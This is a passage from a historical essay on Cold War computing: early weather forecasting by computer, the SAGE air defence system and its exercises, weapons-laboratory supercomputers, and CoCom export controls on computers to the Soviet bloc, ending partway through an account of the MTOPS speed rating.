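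Japan is the clearest example. Shigekata Syono, a professor in Tokyo, had a research group working on the method in 1950. His students tutored part-time to support themselves, their largest grant came from a newspaper, and their only computer was a slow one built from electrical relays. They still published quickly and were the first to apply such a model to the tracks of typhoons, but Japan could not run operational forecasts until the weather agency got its IBM 704 in 1959. By the early 1960s, almost a dozen of Syono's students had emigrated to American universities.

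Sweden had one of the best computers in the world, so it is not an example of a small country succeeding with less computing. The government had wanted to buy an American machine, but in 1948 the State Department signalled that it would tightly control exports of such machines to all countries. The Swedes built their own instead, drawing heavily on von Neumann's Princeton design. Their computer, BESK, was running by December 1953 and was briefly the fastest anywhere. The export restriction had helped to produce a rival machine within about five years. The Swedish computer industry did not last, and Yang thinks that the later relaxation of American controls, which let IBM in, contributed greatly to its end.

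The Swedes also had Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had led American meteorology during the war and returned to a chair the government created in Stockholm. Time on BESK was expensive, and the national weather institute thought the method too experimental to pay for. Rossby went to the air force, for which the cost was small. In September 1954, during manoeuvres with 45,000 troops, his group produced forecasts up to three days ahead that did much better than the forecasters' own judgement. The weather institute did not run its own operational forecasts on BESK until 1961, seven years later.

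The United States gained less from being first than the table suggests. Its three weather services set up a joint unit that began issuing daily computer forecasts in 1955, but the early forecasts were disappointing. Accuracy first improved measurably in 1958, and by about 1960 computer forecasts had begun to beat human ones. By then Japan was running forecasts too, on the same model of computer that the Americans had installed in 1958. The early start gave the Americans experience with practical problems, such as feeding in data automatically, which Yang thinks helped them later.

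Britain is the exception in the table, and Yang attributes this partly to its institutions. The Met Office had borrowed its first computer time from Lyons, a catering company, and later used Manchester University's machine at weekends. The head of its research programme, Reginald Sutcliffe, favoured a more realistic but more demanding model of the atmosphere than the one Charney had used, and he had little enthusiasm for machines making the forecasts in future. In 1965 a new director, John Mason, announced that operational forecasts would begin within a month. His staff asked for another six to twelve months, but they met his deadline, and the forecast on the day of the press conference was the best for several months.

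The delay may have been due to a slow computer as well as to poor management, since the Met Office got a new machine in 1965, the same year Mason arrived. By Yang's figures, the machine it bought in 1959 did only 300 operations a second, a fortieth of the speed of Japan's, and the 1965 replacement was 200 times as fast.

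## Programme records: SAGE air defence and the firms that built it

Air defence has a much tighter deadline than weather forecasting. In the Second World War, British controllers plotted radar reports by hand and were sometimes five minutes behind. In that time a propeller bomber at 225 miles an hour flew about 19 miles, which was tolerable, but a jet at 600 miles an hour would fly 50. The US Air Force built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to track jets across North America and direct fighters and missiles to intercept them.

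The Soviet Union never attacked with bombers, so the programme records cannot show how well SAGE would have worked against them. The closest thing to a test was a series of exercises whose results stayed secret until 1997.

### From flight simulator to air defence computer

In September 1949 an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with radioactive debris on its filter papers, which showed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT set up to design SAGE, begins its history of the project with this flight.

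By the end of that year, a committee under George Valley of MIT had already identified the main weakness in American air defence as its inability to detect low-flying bombers early. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber close to the ground stays hidden until it is near. The crew would also detect the radar's signal before the radar detected the bomber, so they could dive in time and would need to fly low for only about a tenth of the journey. The only solution the committee saw was a huge number of radars with overlapping coverage, which would produce more reports than people could plot by hand.

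MIT already had a computer that might handle the work. Jay Forrester's team had designed Whirlwind as a flight simulator for the Navy, so it had to respond as fast as a pilot moved the controls. In September 1950 the team fed it radar data while an aircraft flew past. Whirlwind's weak point was its memory, which used unreliable vacuum tubes. Forrester replaced them with magnetic cores, tiny rings that each store one digit by the direction in which they are magnetised. According to MITRE, his team wired in the first bank of cores on 8 August 1953. From that October until June 1954 they tested the system with a trial radar network on Cape Cod, flying aircraft against it two afternoons a week.

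IBM won the contract to turn this into a production machine, the AN/FSQ-7. Its president, Thomas Watson Jr., recalled working harder for the contract than for any other sale in his life. The AN/FSQ-7 could hold nearly 70,000 numbers in its core memory, compared with ENIAC's twenty. The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998) gives each SAGE centre over 49,000 tubes and a power consumption of three megawatts. With that many tubes, something would always be failing, so each centre had two complete computers. One ran the air defence while the other stood by, and the staff regularly switched between them to repair the idle one.

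### One aircraft, from radar to interceptor

The first centre opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey in June 1958. An aircraft approaching New York from the Atlantic would have gone through these steps:

1. A radar on the coast detects the aircraft. Equipment at the radar site turns its direction and distance into digits and sends them down a dedicated telephone line.
2. The computer at McGuire compares this report with earlier ones, including those from other radars, and joins them into a track with a position, course and speed.
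3. The track appears on an operator's screen. The operator points a light gun at it and pulls the trigger, which tells the computer which track to mark as "pending".
4. If the track matches a flight plan that the pilot has filed, the aircraft counts as friendly. If it does not match, controllers try the radio, and if nobody answers, a fighter takes off within minutes to look.
5. If the aircraft is hostile, the computer works out which fighters and missiles can reach it, and an officer chooses between them.
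6. The centre sends the fighter a course to follow. From 1961, some centres could send it by radio directly to the fighter's autopilot.

If the aircraft flew on towards Boston, the computer passed the track to the next centre. Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test* reports that McGuire had 106 screens and could follow 400 aircraft at once. Before SAGE, controllers used slide rules and drew flight paths in grease pencil on plastic boards.

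The basic idea worked. In August 1958 a prototype computer at Kingston, New York, guided an anti-aircraft missile launched from Florida to its target.

### What it cost

The Air Force originally planned 46 centres. Counts of completed centres range from 22 to 27, apparently depending on whether they include the Canadian centre at North Bay and the combat centres, which each supervised several direction centres.

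The total cost is just as uncertain. IBM puts it at about $8 billion, while the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it at over $10 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, even the lower figure is four times the $2 billion the United States spent developing the atomic bomb.

The computers were a small part of the programme's cost. At IBM's figure of $30 million each, its 56 machines would have cost about $1.7 billion. But Dr. Dobb's *History of Computing #1* puts IBM's income from SAGE at some $500 million, similar to the value of the production contract, which would be about $9 million a machine. The $30 million figure therefore looks too high, or includes more than the hardware. Depending on the figure used, the computers account for about 6 or 21 per cent of an $8 billion programme. The rest paid for things like radars, buildings, telephone lines and staff.

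The software had about a million instructions, of which about 125,000 ran the air defence itself. Each instruction cost about $50, so the million would have cost about $50 million, under 1 per cent of SAGE's total cost. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, began helping MIT with the programming in April 1955 and later turned the group doing this work into a separate company, the System Development Corporation.

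### What the Sky Shield exercises showed

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, held three exercises called Sky Shield between 1960 and 1962. Civil aircraft stayed on the ground across the continent while American and British bombers acted as the Soviet air force. The first exercise used 310 bombers against about 360 fighters. The second, on 14 October 1961, lasted twelve hours.

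According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Thin Aluminum Line*, the MIT group estimated that a system like SAGE could destroy 60 or 70 per cent of the attackers. Declassified results show that NORAD's defences would have intercepted a quarter at most.

Most of the bombers got through because the defenders did not know where they were. Nearly half of the low-altitude flights escaped detection. Of the aircraft that the radars detected, 40 per cent evaded tracking by changing height or formation. If the same share of detected low-flying aircraft did so, the defenders were still following only about 30 per cent of all low-altitude flights (0.5 × 0.6) when it was time to intercept. Low-flying bombers had worried Valley's committee twelve years earlier. NORAD counted anything below 5,000 feet as low, and admitted that a real enemy would fly lower, where its radars were weakest.

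Groups of up to four high-flying bombers also got past the outer radar lines, even at the altitudes where tracking was best. Britain sent eight Vulcan bombers at 56,000 feet. A fighter "shot down" the first near Labrador, and the other seven landed in Newfoundland.

A faster computer could not have followed aircraft that the radars missed, but even within radar coverage, SAGE tracked less than a third of the total distance that aircraft flew. NORAD had prepared for advanced electronic jamming. The bombers also dropped chaff, metal-coated filaments that reflect radar, which confused the system so badly that controllers had to track by hand again. By the time they could pick out the bombers, many were already close enough to drop their weapons.

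SAGE's bigger problem was that it could not stop missiles. The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, ten months before the centre at McGuire opened. The centres were also easy targets. They were designed to withstand a blast pressure of five pounds per square inch, which a large hydrogen bomb would exceed from several miles away.

### Was it worth having anyway?

General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, refused to give a score for the second exercise. He said it was meant to train people to use the system, and that flight safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted the results. The safety rules may well have limited what the fighters could do. But leaving out the explosions would usually have made the defence look better than it was, since a real attack would have destroyed some of the radars, telephone lines and SAGE centres.

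The 142nd Wing's *Remembering Operation Sky Shield II, October 14-15, 1961* calls an interception rate of about 25 per cent significant, with room for improvement. That would be true against ordinary bombs, because an air force that loses a quarter of its aircraft on each raid soon has none left, but a nuclear attack needs only one raid. If a quarter of 310 bombers had been stopped, about 230 would still have got through. About 110 would have got through even if SAGE had met its designers' estimate.

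The better argument for SAGE is that it might have deterred an attack. Soviet planners did not have the Sky Shield results, so they may have thought the system was much better than it was. But only Soviet documents could show whether SAGE influenced their plans. SAGE was also useful in peacetime because it could check about 600 civilian flights a day against their flight plans as they approached the continent.

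Sky Shield helped the American bomber force more clearly than it helped the defenders. Johnson (2025) finds in *Operation Sky Shield* that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the bombers' tactics, which still relied on flying high and in formation. The bomber command switched to sending aircraft singly at low altitude, strengthened its bombers, adopted radar jamming and cancelled some planned high-altitude designs.

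The Air Force seems to have noticed that SAGE was becoming less valuable. It built about half the centres it had planned and cancelled a transistorised replacement for the AN/FSQ-7, so the bunker at North Bay opened in 1963 with a vacuum-tube computer. But it kept the system running for about another twenty years.

### What IBM gained

IBM benefited much more from SAGE than the Air Force did. IBM says SAGE brought in 80 per cent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Noble, in *IBM Research Center*, gives a lower figure for the whole decade, with Air Force contracts, including work on SAGE and the B-52 bomber, providing over half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing. IBM had about 300 people working full time on SAGE at the end of 1953 and more than 7,000 by 1958.

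IBM also learned a lot from MIT. The MIT engineers had considered IBM's 701 as a basis for the SAGE computer and rejected it because it made too many errors. Norman Taylor, one of Forrester's managers, recalled that IBM had seemed "awful stupid to us" and was still designing its circuits as if for radio and television. According to History of Computer Communications, IBM was struggling in the summer of 1954 to make its 702 computer competitive, mainly because it could not give the machine enough memory. It learned about Forrester's memory cores and announced two new computers, the 704 and 705, the same year.

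IBM was offering core memory to other customers about a year after Whirlwind first used it, and four years before the first SAGE centre opened. By 1959 the Japanese weather agency had an IBM 704. The Air Force had paid for much of the development but gained only a very short lead in this technology, because it had hired a company whose business was selling computers.

IBM used its experience of real-time computing in the same way. Airline booking is quite similar to air defence in that people in many places need to read and change one set of records and get answers within seconds. Perry Crawford, who had advised Forrester while working for the Navy, joined IBM in 1952 and identified airline reservations as a promising market. This led IBM to build SABRE for American Airlines. SABRE became the largest real-time computer system in commercial use.

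Dr. Dobb's suggests that without SAGE, IBM might have lacked the money, or even the knowledge, to develop the System/360, the family of computers that dominated the market from the mid-1960s. This is plausible but unproven. IBM was already selling the 701 to weapons laboratories and aircraft makers, and it had other government contracts. But SAGE did give IBM several years of paid practice at making large, reliable computers in quantity, far more than its competitors got.

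### How historians have judged SAGE

In *Creating the Computer* (1988), the economist Kenneth Flamm places SAGE in a wider pattern of government money building up the American computer industry. His claim is the easiest to check because contracts and product announcements have dates. Kent Redmond and Thomas Smith follow the engineers in *From Whirlwind to MITRE* (2000), and on their evidence SAGE was a considerable technical success, regardless of what happened to the bomber threat. Thomas Hughes focuses more on management in *Rescuing Prometheus* (1998), describing SAGE as a project that taught universities, companies and the military how to build very large systems together. SAGE also left behind permanent organisations, including MITRE, a non-profit company that took over much of the engineering in 1958.

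Paul Edwards is more critical in *The Closed World* (1996). According to the IT History Society's *SAGE and the Origins of Modern Computing*, he puts SAGE at the centre of the "closed world", his term for a Cold War way of thinking in which computers could watch and control the whole globe. In his view, much of the system's importance lay in the promise of control, which did not depend on whether SAGE could stop bombers. A Tech Monitor review concluded from the book that officials had invested billions as "an act of faith in an unproven technology".

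Edwards can explain why the Air Force kept SAGE after its own exercises had gone so badly. A simpler explanation is that the Air Force had already spent most of the money. The last American centre opened two months after the second Sky Shield exercise of October 1961. The cuts to the programme also suggest that commanders were less attached to the idea than his account implies. But he is right that public demand for a shield against bombers was a major reason for building one, and the official history from the Office of Air Force History also mentions this pressure.

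### The weapons laboratories as customers

The nuclear weapons laboratories bought far fewer computers than the Air Force did for SAGE, but they always wanted the fastest. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie examines how much their demand for speed shaped the machines.

Weapons designers needed so much computing power because they modelled explosions in small steps of space and time, as Tikhonov's group had done by hand in Moscow. In the early 1960s a two-dimensional model might have divided the weapon into 2,500 cells and needed half a million arithmetic operations for each step in time. By about 1990 a three-dimensional model had 125,000 cells, with more quantities to calculate in each, and needed 2.5 billion operations for each step, 5,000 times as many. Halving the width of the cells would have multiplied that by eight. The weapons improved much more slowly. MacKenzie reports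 that those of the 1970s were about twice as good as those of the 1960s, and that by the late 1980s designers found even a 10 per cent improvement hard.

| Machine | What the laboratories did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LARC | Livermore commissioned it and insisted on transistors | Cost $19 million to develop, against a bid of $2.85 million; two built |
| IBM Stretch | Eight Los Alamos staff worked full time on the design | Lost money; eight sold; IBM reused many of its techniques |
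| CDC 6600 | Livermore bought one before it worked | A success; about 100 built |
| CDC STAR-100 | Livermore sought a radical new design | Years of trouble; Los Alamos refused to buy one |
| Cray-1 | Los Alamos had the first one free for six months | A success |

The laboratories mattered most when a manufacturer needed someone to share the risk. According to Seidel, IBM's project manager for Stretch later testified that he could not remember considering anyone but the laboratories able to afford the new technology. The 6600 was straining the finances of Control Data, a young company, so Livermore bought one while it was, in one participant's words, "still a small bit of junk". A Livermore weapons designer used his contacts in Congress to help find the money.

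The laboratories had much less control over what they got. Stretch was supposed to run Monte Carlo programs 240 times as fast as the IBM 704, but ran them only 11 times as fast. It gained speed by starting several instructions at once, which worked poorly for Monte Carlo programs because their next step often depended on the last result. Stretch did have enough memory for a two-dimensional weapon model, which let the laboratories redesign and retest weapons within a single series of nuclear tests in 1962.

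In the mid-1960s Livermore's computer specialists wanted a machine called SOLOMON, with many small processors running in parallel. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the laboratory, would not pay to develop it and offered only to lease the finished machine. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, decided this was too risky and broke up the design team. Livermore got the STAR-100 instead, and one of the laboratory's staff complained that they did no physics for seven years while learning to use it.

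*Purchasing Power* (Cameron 2017) describes how Los Alamos's search for a new supercomputer in the mid-1960s turned into a dispute between the laboratory's computing experts and the people who used the machines.

In *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories*, MacKenzie concludes that the laboratories did much to define the supercomputer as the machine that could do scientific arithmetic fastest, but had relatively little influence on specific designs. This fits the cases in the table, although it may understate the laboratories' role in software. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says manufacturers' systems drew on its early work in areas such as time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once.

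The laboratories did not get exclusive use of the machines they sponsored. Of the eight Stretch computers that IBM sold, four went to nuclear research and development, and the buyers included the British weapons laboratory and the French atomic energy commission. Los Alamos had therefore helped design a computer that France would use in its nuclear programme while the United States was trying to hold that programme back.

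The laboratories also became less important to the manufacturers as the market grew. The laboratories bought around ten machines from each generation, but by the end of the 1980s Cray's company had installed at least 147 of its X-MP, the successor to the Cray-1. Computer staff at both laboratories agreed that their influence was declining.

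## Archives and intelligence reports: keeping computers from the Soviet bloc

Government files document well which computers the United States and its CoCom partners let the Soviet Union buy and which they refused. How the Soviet Union used the machines it got is less certain, because much of the evidence consists of estimates American intelligence agencies made from outside the country.

### How CoCom worked

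CoCom was a committee that met regularly in Paris. Its members were the United States, most of the other NATO countries and Japan, and by 1989 it had 17. They negotiated shared lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, including computers, software, telephone equipment and machine tools. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a study of what CoCom can teach about present controls on China, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". It never became a treaty, because some governments did not want to draw attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade.

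A member that wanted to sell something on the list could ask the others for an exception. It had to show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to end up in military use. In the 1970s members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The United States asked for more as its relations with Moscow improved, which encouraged the others to do the same.

Of CoCom's members, only the United States controlled re-exports as well as exports, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. If a firm in a neutral country bought an American computer, it needed American permission to sell it on to Moscow. The other members had less reason to want such a rule, since Eastern Europe was a large and growing market for their companies. CoCom's early lists, which banned things like typewriters, did not help its reputation.

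### From embargo to inspected sales

CoCom began controlling computers in 1958. The historian Mario Daniels describes the policy until 1971 as a strict embargo in *Safeguarding Détente*, a 2022 article reprinted by the German academic exchange service (DAAD 2024). But by 1967 the United States was already willing to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, according to *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on export controls in the 1960s (Cappiello 2010).

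By then the Soviet Union was far behind in the number of computers it built as well as their speed. The CIA estimated that it built 800 in 1970, when American companies built 16,000.

The first large sale began with a physics institute at Serpukhov, which had the world's largest proton accelerator. The Soviet government wanted a CDC 6600 for it, but was also negotiating for two 1906-A computers from ICL, the largest British manufacturer. The 6600 was about five times as fast. In the summer of 1970 the United States refused a licence for the 6600, and in November it vetoed the British sale in CoCom. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the matter with President Nixon. The State Department favoured selling with conditions, while the Pentagon opposed any sale. Nixon approved the British sale in May 1971.

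The conditions became American policy in March 1974, in a secret memorandum signed by Kissinger. It rated computers by their processing data rate, the number of bits they could handle in a second. Anything rated above 32 million needed special "safeguards" after the sale, as did some smaller machines. Daniels lists five that the government used in the 1970s:

- Western specialists could inspect the computer, usually every month for the largest machines.
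- The buyer had to keep a record of every computation and hand it to the US embassy, which passed it to intelligence analysts.
- The seller had to reduce the computer's power if it was larger than the stated job required.
- The contract limited the stock of spare parts. Large computers broke down often, so a buyer who broke the rules could soon be left with a machine that did not work.
- In exceptional cases, the seller's staff lived near the computer and watched it for years.

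Few sales involved all five safeguards. The seller paid for them, and ICL spent £60,000 to £80,000 a year safeguarding the Serpukhov computers. A British delegate to CoCom complained that ten years of quarterly visits could cost more than the profit on a sale. The Americans replied that safeguards were "not a cost issue but a security issue".

The Soviet government evidently wanted the computers very much, because it accepted these terms "without demur" even though it kept international nuclear inspectors out of the country until 1986.

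| Computer | Rating (million bits a second) | Soviet user | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 | 13 | Largest Soviet-made computer | – |
| IBM 370/145 | 24.5 | Intourist travel agency | Licensed, September 1976 |
| ICL 1906-A | 44 | Serpukhov physics institute | Approved, May 1971 |
| IBM 370/158 | 44 | Kama River truck plant | Approved, 1974–75 |
| Two IBM 370/158s | 88 | Intourist travel agency | Refused, September 1975 |
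| CDC Cyber 76 | 723.5 | Moscow weather centre | Refused, June 1977 |

The two entries for Intourist show how scaling down worked. The agency wanted a booking system in time for the 1980 Olympics. It was refused a licence, then got one a year later by accepting a much smaller computer.

### A sale: the Kama River truck plant

The Kama River plant was the largest construction project in the Soviet five-year plan for 1971–75. It was supposed to make 150,000 trucks a year and used $1.3 billion of Western technology. In May 1974 IBM signed a contract to supply two linked computers, which the two sides later replaced with a single, newer 370/158.

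In December the American government said it would license the sale if there were enough safeguards. IBM resisted for another three months. It did not like asking employees who lived in the Soviet Union "to engage in surveillance", and it wanted to send fewer reports. The government refused to reduce the reporting, and IBM gave in. Its engineers would stay at the plant for three years, with access to the computer at all times. Monthly inspections would continue indefinitely, and IBM would report each month on how the plant used its computer time.

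As far as anyone knows, the plant kept to the agreement. Control Data told Congress in 1977 that the Soviet Union had never broken a safeguard agreement, and even a Pentagon report hostile to the sales did not claim a violation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the records would not show a diversion that nobody noticed.

But the safeguards covered only the computer, so the plant could follow all of them and still supply trucks to the army. American politicians were outraged when trucks made at the plant turned up in the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

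### A refusal: the Moscow weather centre

In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76, another name for the CDC 7600, to the Soviet weather service. Moscow was one of three world centres for a United Nations weather project, along with Washington and Melbourne. The Moscow centre had one BESM-6 computer, with a sixteenth of the computing power of the project's regional centre in Montreal. The American weather agency thought the Soviet centre needed a much better computer, and Control Data argued that better Soviet data would improve American forecasts too. But the American military used the same model to design nuclear weapons, guide missiles and break codes.

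Control Data offered stricter safeguards than any earlier seller. Two employees would live in Moscow, and one would hold the only copy of an operating system written specially for this machine. If anyone tried to run the computer with other software, it would stop and record the attempt. Staff in the United States would also monitor the computer over a communications line.

A group of 26 government experts unanimously rejected the offer in June 1976. They thought that Soviet users could hide military work in runs of 100 milliseconds, too short to detect, and that these runs would eventually add up to something important. This standard was much tougher than in 1971, when an expert panel on the Serpukhov sale concluded that secretly using less than about 25 per cent of the computer's capacity, even over two years or more, would not be worth the trouble.

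Control Data replied that to steal ten hours a month in runs of 100 milliseconds, Soviet users would have to slip in 360,000 jobs, or 12,000 a day, which would appear in the logs. By comparison, an American nuclear laboratory used its machine for 350 hours a month.

The ratings in the table support the company on this point. Ten hours on a Cyber 76 equalled about 560 hours on a BESM-6, so the theft would have given Soviet weapons designers less than the use of one more BESM-6, which Soviet industry could build. But the old limit of 25 per cent would have been far too high for such a fast machine, since a quarter of a Cyber 76 matched about 14 BESM-6s. A single rating is a crude way to compare computers, especially for jobs that need a large memory, but the right limit was probably somewhere between the two.

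The Commerce Department refused the licence on 23 June 1977. A year earlier, Kissinger had recommended letting the French nuclear weapons division have the same model.

### Why the sales stopped

The decision was partly political. Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021), a history of Control Data's business in Eastern Europe, dates the Pentagon's harder line to November 1975, when President Ford reorganised his cabinet and made Donald Rumsfeld defence secretary.

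A new argument also emerged against selling computers under any safeguards. A Pentagon panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, reported in February 1976 that the most valuable thing a country could export was the knowledge of how to design and manufacture products. Soviet staff who used a large American computer would become better programmers and technicians, and inspections could not undo what they had learned. Bucy also doubted that companies would report violations by their own customers.

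Bucy was probably right about the conflict of interest, but his case against selling the computers themselves was weaker. The same report said that even selling manufacturing equipment did not in itself reveal how to design the product, and Daniels points out that it is hard to see why selling a finished computer would reveal more. Bucy's answer was that computers taught people to manage large and complex systems. That is plausible, but it would apply to almost any advanced machine.

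The Pentagon adopted Bucy's recommendations in August 1977, and some of them went into the Export Administration Act of 1979. According to Phenomenal World, the act made officials pay more attention to a technology's possible uses than to the buyer's stated purpose. As a result, Control Data's plans to have low-capacity disk drives made in Eastern Europe came under closer scrutiny.

Sales of the largest computers to the Soviet bloc ended by about 1980. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States also pressed its partners to restrict personal computers. The Economist wrote in 1984 that anybody could buy them "at a thousand different places".

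### Smuggling

The Soviet Union acquired Western technology covertly as well as under licence. In 1963 the KGB set up a branch called Directorate T for the covert work. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers around the world, including some sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. The officers placed people in Western firms and bribed customs officials.

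Smugglers usually obtained computers through front companies. Inventing Europe's *Circumventing restrictions* describes how Western businesspeople helped set up firms that bought computers legally and then smuggled them into the Soviet Union. To the seller, such a firm looked like an ordinary Western customer. Smugglers often sent the goods through a third country, a practice called transshipment, or named a false end user on the papers. CoCom could not track a computer after it left the factory, so it often could not detect the smuggling.

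Galeev and Sastry name two large cases: a ring that smuggled semiconductor equipment between 1977 and 1980, and the 1983 diversion of VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment. They say both directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, but do not estimate how much.

Neither case led to much of a response from Washington. According to Galeev and Sastry, only one violation ever did, and it involved machine tools. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, and the United States sanctioned both companies. Galeev and Sastry think the United States reacted so strongly partly because it was also worried about competition from Japan, and partly because the companies had not tried to use a third country to hide the shipment.

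In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through the intelligence services. If so, controls on legal sales covered only a small part of the problem. But the reliance on intelligence services also suggests that these controls had closed the easier route to many of the things the Soviet military wanted most. A smuggled computer was also likely to be less useful than a licensed one. IBM's engineers lived at the Kama plant and could repair its machine, while a buyer who had used a front company would have struggled to get help from the manufacturer.

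### What happened after the computers arrived

Soviet organisations wasted much of the effort they put into getting these machines. Galeev and Sastry cite Soviet archives in which ministries, factories and intelligence departments compete for the same Western products and often outbid each other. A truck plant, military factories, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all sought the same IBM computer. Industrial ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines. Nobody seems to have been responsible for deciding where a scarce computer would be most useful.

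New equipment also took a long time to change how people worked. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* gives an example from a simpler technology, the photocopier. Xerox had sold the Soviet Union 4,000 of them, but a 1975 survey found that 85 per cent of design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. A 1969 CIA assessment had already concluded that the Soviet system delayed the introduction of foreign technology, whether bought or copied.

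According to Cappiello, Soviet computing was a real challenge to the West in the late 1950s in design, though not in mass production. In 1967 the Soviet leadership made importing foreign computers part of its plan for expanding the industry. It also made its most important decision, which was to move resources from original research to copying Western models. Buying and copying looked quicker and cheaper than research. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister in the industry responsible for computers, later said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

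The main result was the Ryad series, a copy of IBM's System/360. Copying limited how far the Soviet Union could catch up, because engineers had to wait for a machine to reach the market, obtain one, work out how it functioned and then learn to manufacture it. By the time they had finished, IBM was selling something better. The historian Chris Miller, whom Lind and Mastanduno cite, thinks the Soviets' copying of chips likewise "condemned them to backwardness".

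The Soviet computer industry might not have got further by continuing with its own designs. The planned economy was bad at producing computers in quantity even when the designs were Soviet, and cancelling the copies would not have changed that. But after 1967 the industry had largely given up its chance to lead.

### Did the controls work?

American officials disagreed about the size of the gap, let alone its cause.

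| Estimate | Field | American lead | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's director of export controls, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years | Export controls contributed |
| Pentagon, from a KGB source's documents | Microelectronics | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 in the mid-1980s | Soviet acquisition narrowed it |
| CIA, 1986 | Semiconductors | 8–9 years | Mainly Soviet production and management |

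These figures are hard to reconcile. If the lead was ten years in the mid-1970s, it could hardly have been two to five in 1978. For the mid-1980s, the Pentagon's estimate is about half the CIA's. They may have measured different things, since a laboratory can make a few good chips years before a factory can make millions. The Pentagon also had an interest in finding that theft was shrinking the lead, because this supported its request for tighter controls. The CIA report called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the gap. CIA economist James Noren later wrote that the agency had always been sceptical about them, because the United States often failed to get its allies to join in and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

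Historians are divided too. Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite the leaks. Olena Tregub and Marc DeVore also emphasise that the Soviet Union never fully got around the controls, according to a summary of their Foreign Policy article in Euromaidan Press, *Export controls need Cold War-style overhaul to stop weapons tech flow* (2025). In a study of Soviet technology imports that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, Philip Hanson says that the embargo "probably" held back Soviet military power.

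Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably made some difference, but think the Soviet economy's inability to develop civilian technology or make good use of what it got from abroad may have mattered most. They also note that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so CoCom failed if its aim was to prevent that.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Galeev and Sastry say that the critical Soviet problem was allocating and spreading the technology after it arrived, and they later acknowledge that CoCom's results may have been mixed. Their claim that CoCom worked is convincing if it means that the controls made computers scarcer and more expensive for the Soviet Union, but they have not shown that the controls caused most of the gap.

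Merton suggests that the best indirect evidence for the controls is how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. The lobbying shows that Soviet leaders thought Western technology was worth having, but they had also bought photocopiers that they then failed to use.

The two causes are hard to separate because each made the other worse. Ministries would have had less reason to outbid each other for an IBM computer if they could have ordered as many as they liked, although a shortage of dollars would still have limited them. The decision to copy was a Soviet mistake, but Cappiello argues that it was also a response to Western policy. It came within months of the American decision to license simple production lines, when foreign technology was starting to look available but the best of it was still off limits. In her view, both sides' policies together widened the gap.

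The timing favours the organisational explanation for the Soviet lag in computing. Soviet computers came closest to Western ones in the late 1950s, under a strict embargo, and fell further behind as the controls were relaxed. This evidence is not conclusive, because an embargo could have done more damage later on. A few gifted engineers built the early computers one at a time, whereas those of the 1970s needed mass-produced chips and specialised factory equipment.

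A better test would compare Soviet organisations that had the same computer, some under licence with the maker's support and others through smuggling. The Kama plant had a licensed IBM machine with IBM engineers on site. If it used the machine about as well as a Western factory would have, then the trouble elsewhere was probably a lack of computers, parts and support, and the export controls deserve much of the credit. If the plant left it idle or used it badly, then more computers would not have helped much. IBM had to report every month on how the plant used its computer time, so the evidence on Kama may still be in American files. Evidence on smuggled machines would have to come from the ministries and factories that received them.

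Another test would be to compare goods CoCom controlled with similar goods it did not. If the Soviet Union was just as far behind in both, the controls cannot have mattered much. Merton reports that analysts blamed slow adoption for the Soviet lag in most industries, which suggests the controls had little effect, but he cites no study that makes this comparison.

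## Technical assessments: supercomputer export limits from the 1980s to the 2000s

The officials who refused the Soviet weather service a Cyber 76 were judging a single sale. Reviewing each sale this way became impractical in the 1980s, when companies were selling millions of personal computers and Japanese firms had also begun making supercomputers. Regulators needed a rule to separate the few computers worth controlling from the rest, and they based it on speed.

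### From a list of names to a number

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports together. According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), the two governments at first worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models. They added a new model if it could do more than 100 million floating-point operations (the arithmetic that scientific programs mostly use) per second, or 100 Mflops. The US Commerce Department, which issued export licences, settled the conditions of each sale informally with the few American makers. It did not publish the terms, and the makers suspected that Japan was easier on its own companies.

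In 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer. The department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, the peak speed of the Cray-1, a 1970s machine. Two years later it proposed three limits for different groups of countries. In June 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on a single figure of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.

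CoCom had adopted MTOPS the year before because it could rate ordinary computers as well as scientific ones. Officials calculated it in three steps:

1. Take the highest rate, R, at which a processor can do arithmetic, in millions of operations a second.
2. Multiply it by a factor for word length, W, the number of binary digits the processor handles at once. The factor is 1/3 + W/96, so a 64-bit processor counts in full and a 32-bit processor counts for two-thirds.
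3. Add up the processors. If they share one memory, the first counts in full and each of the others for three-quarters.

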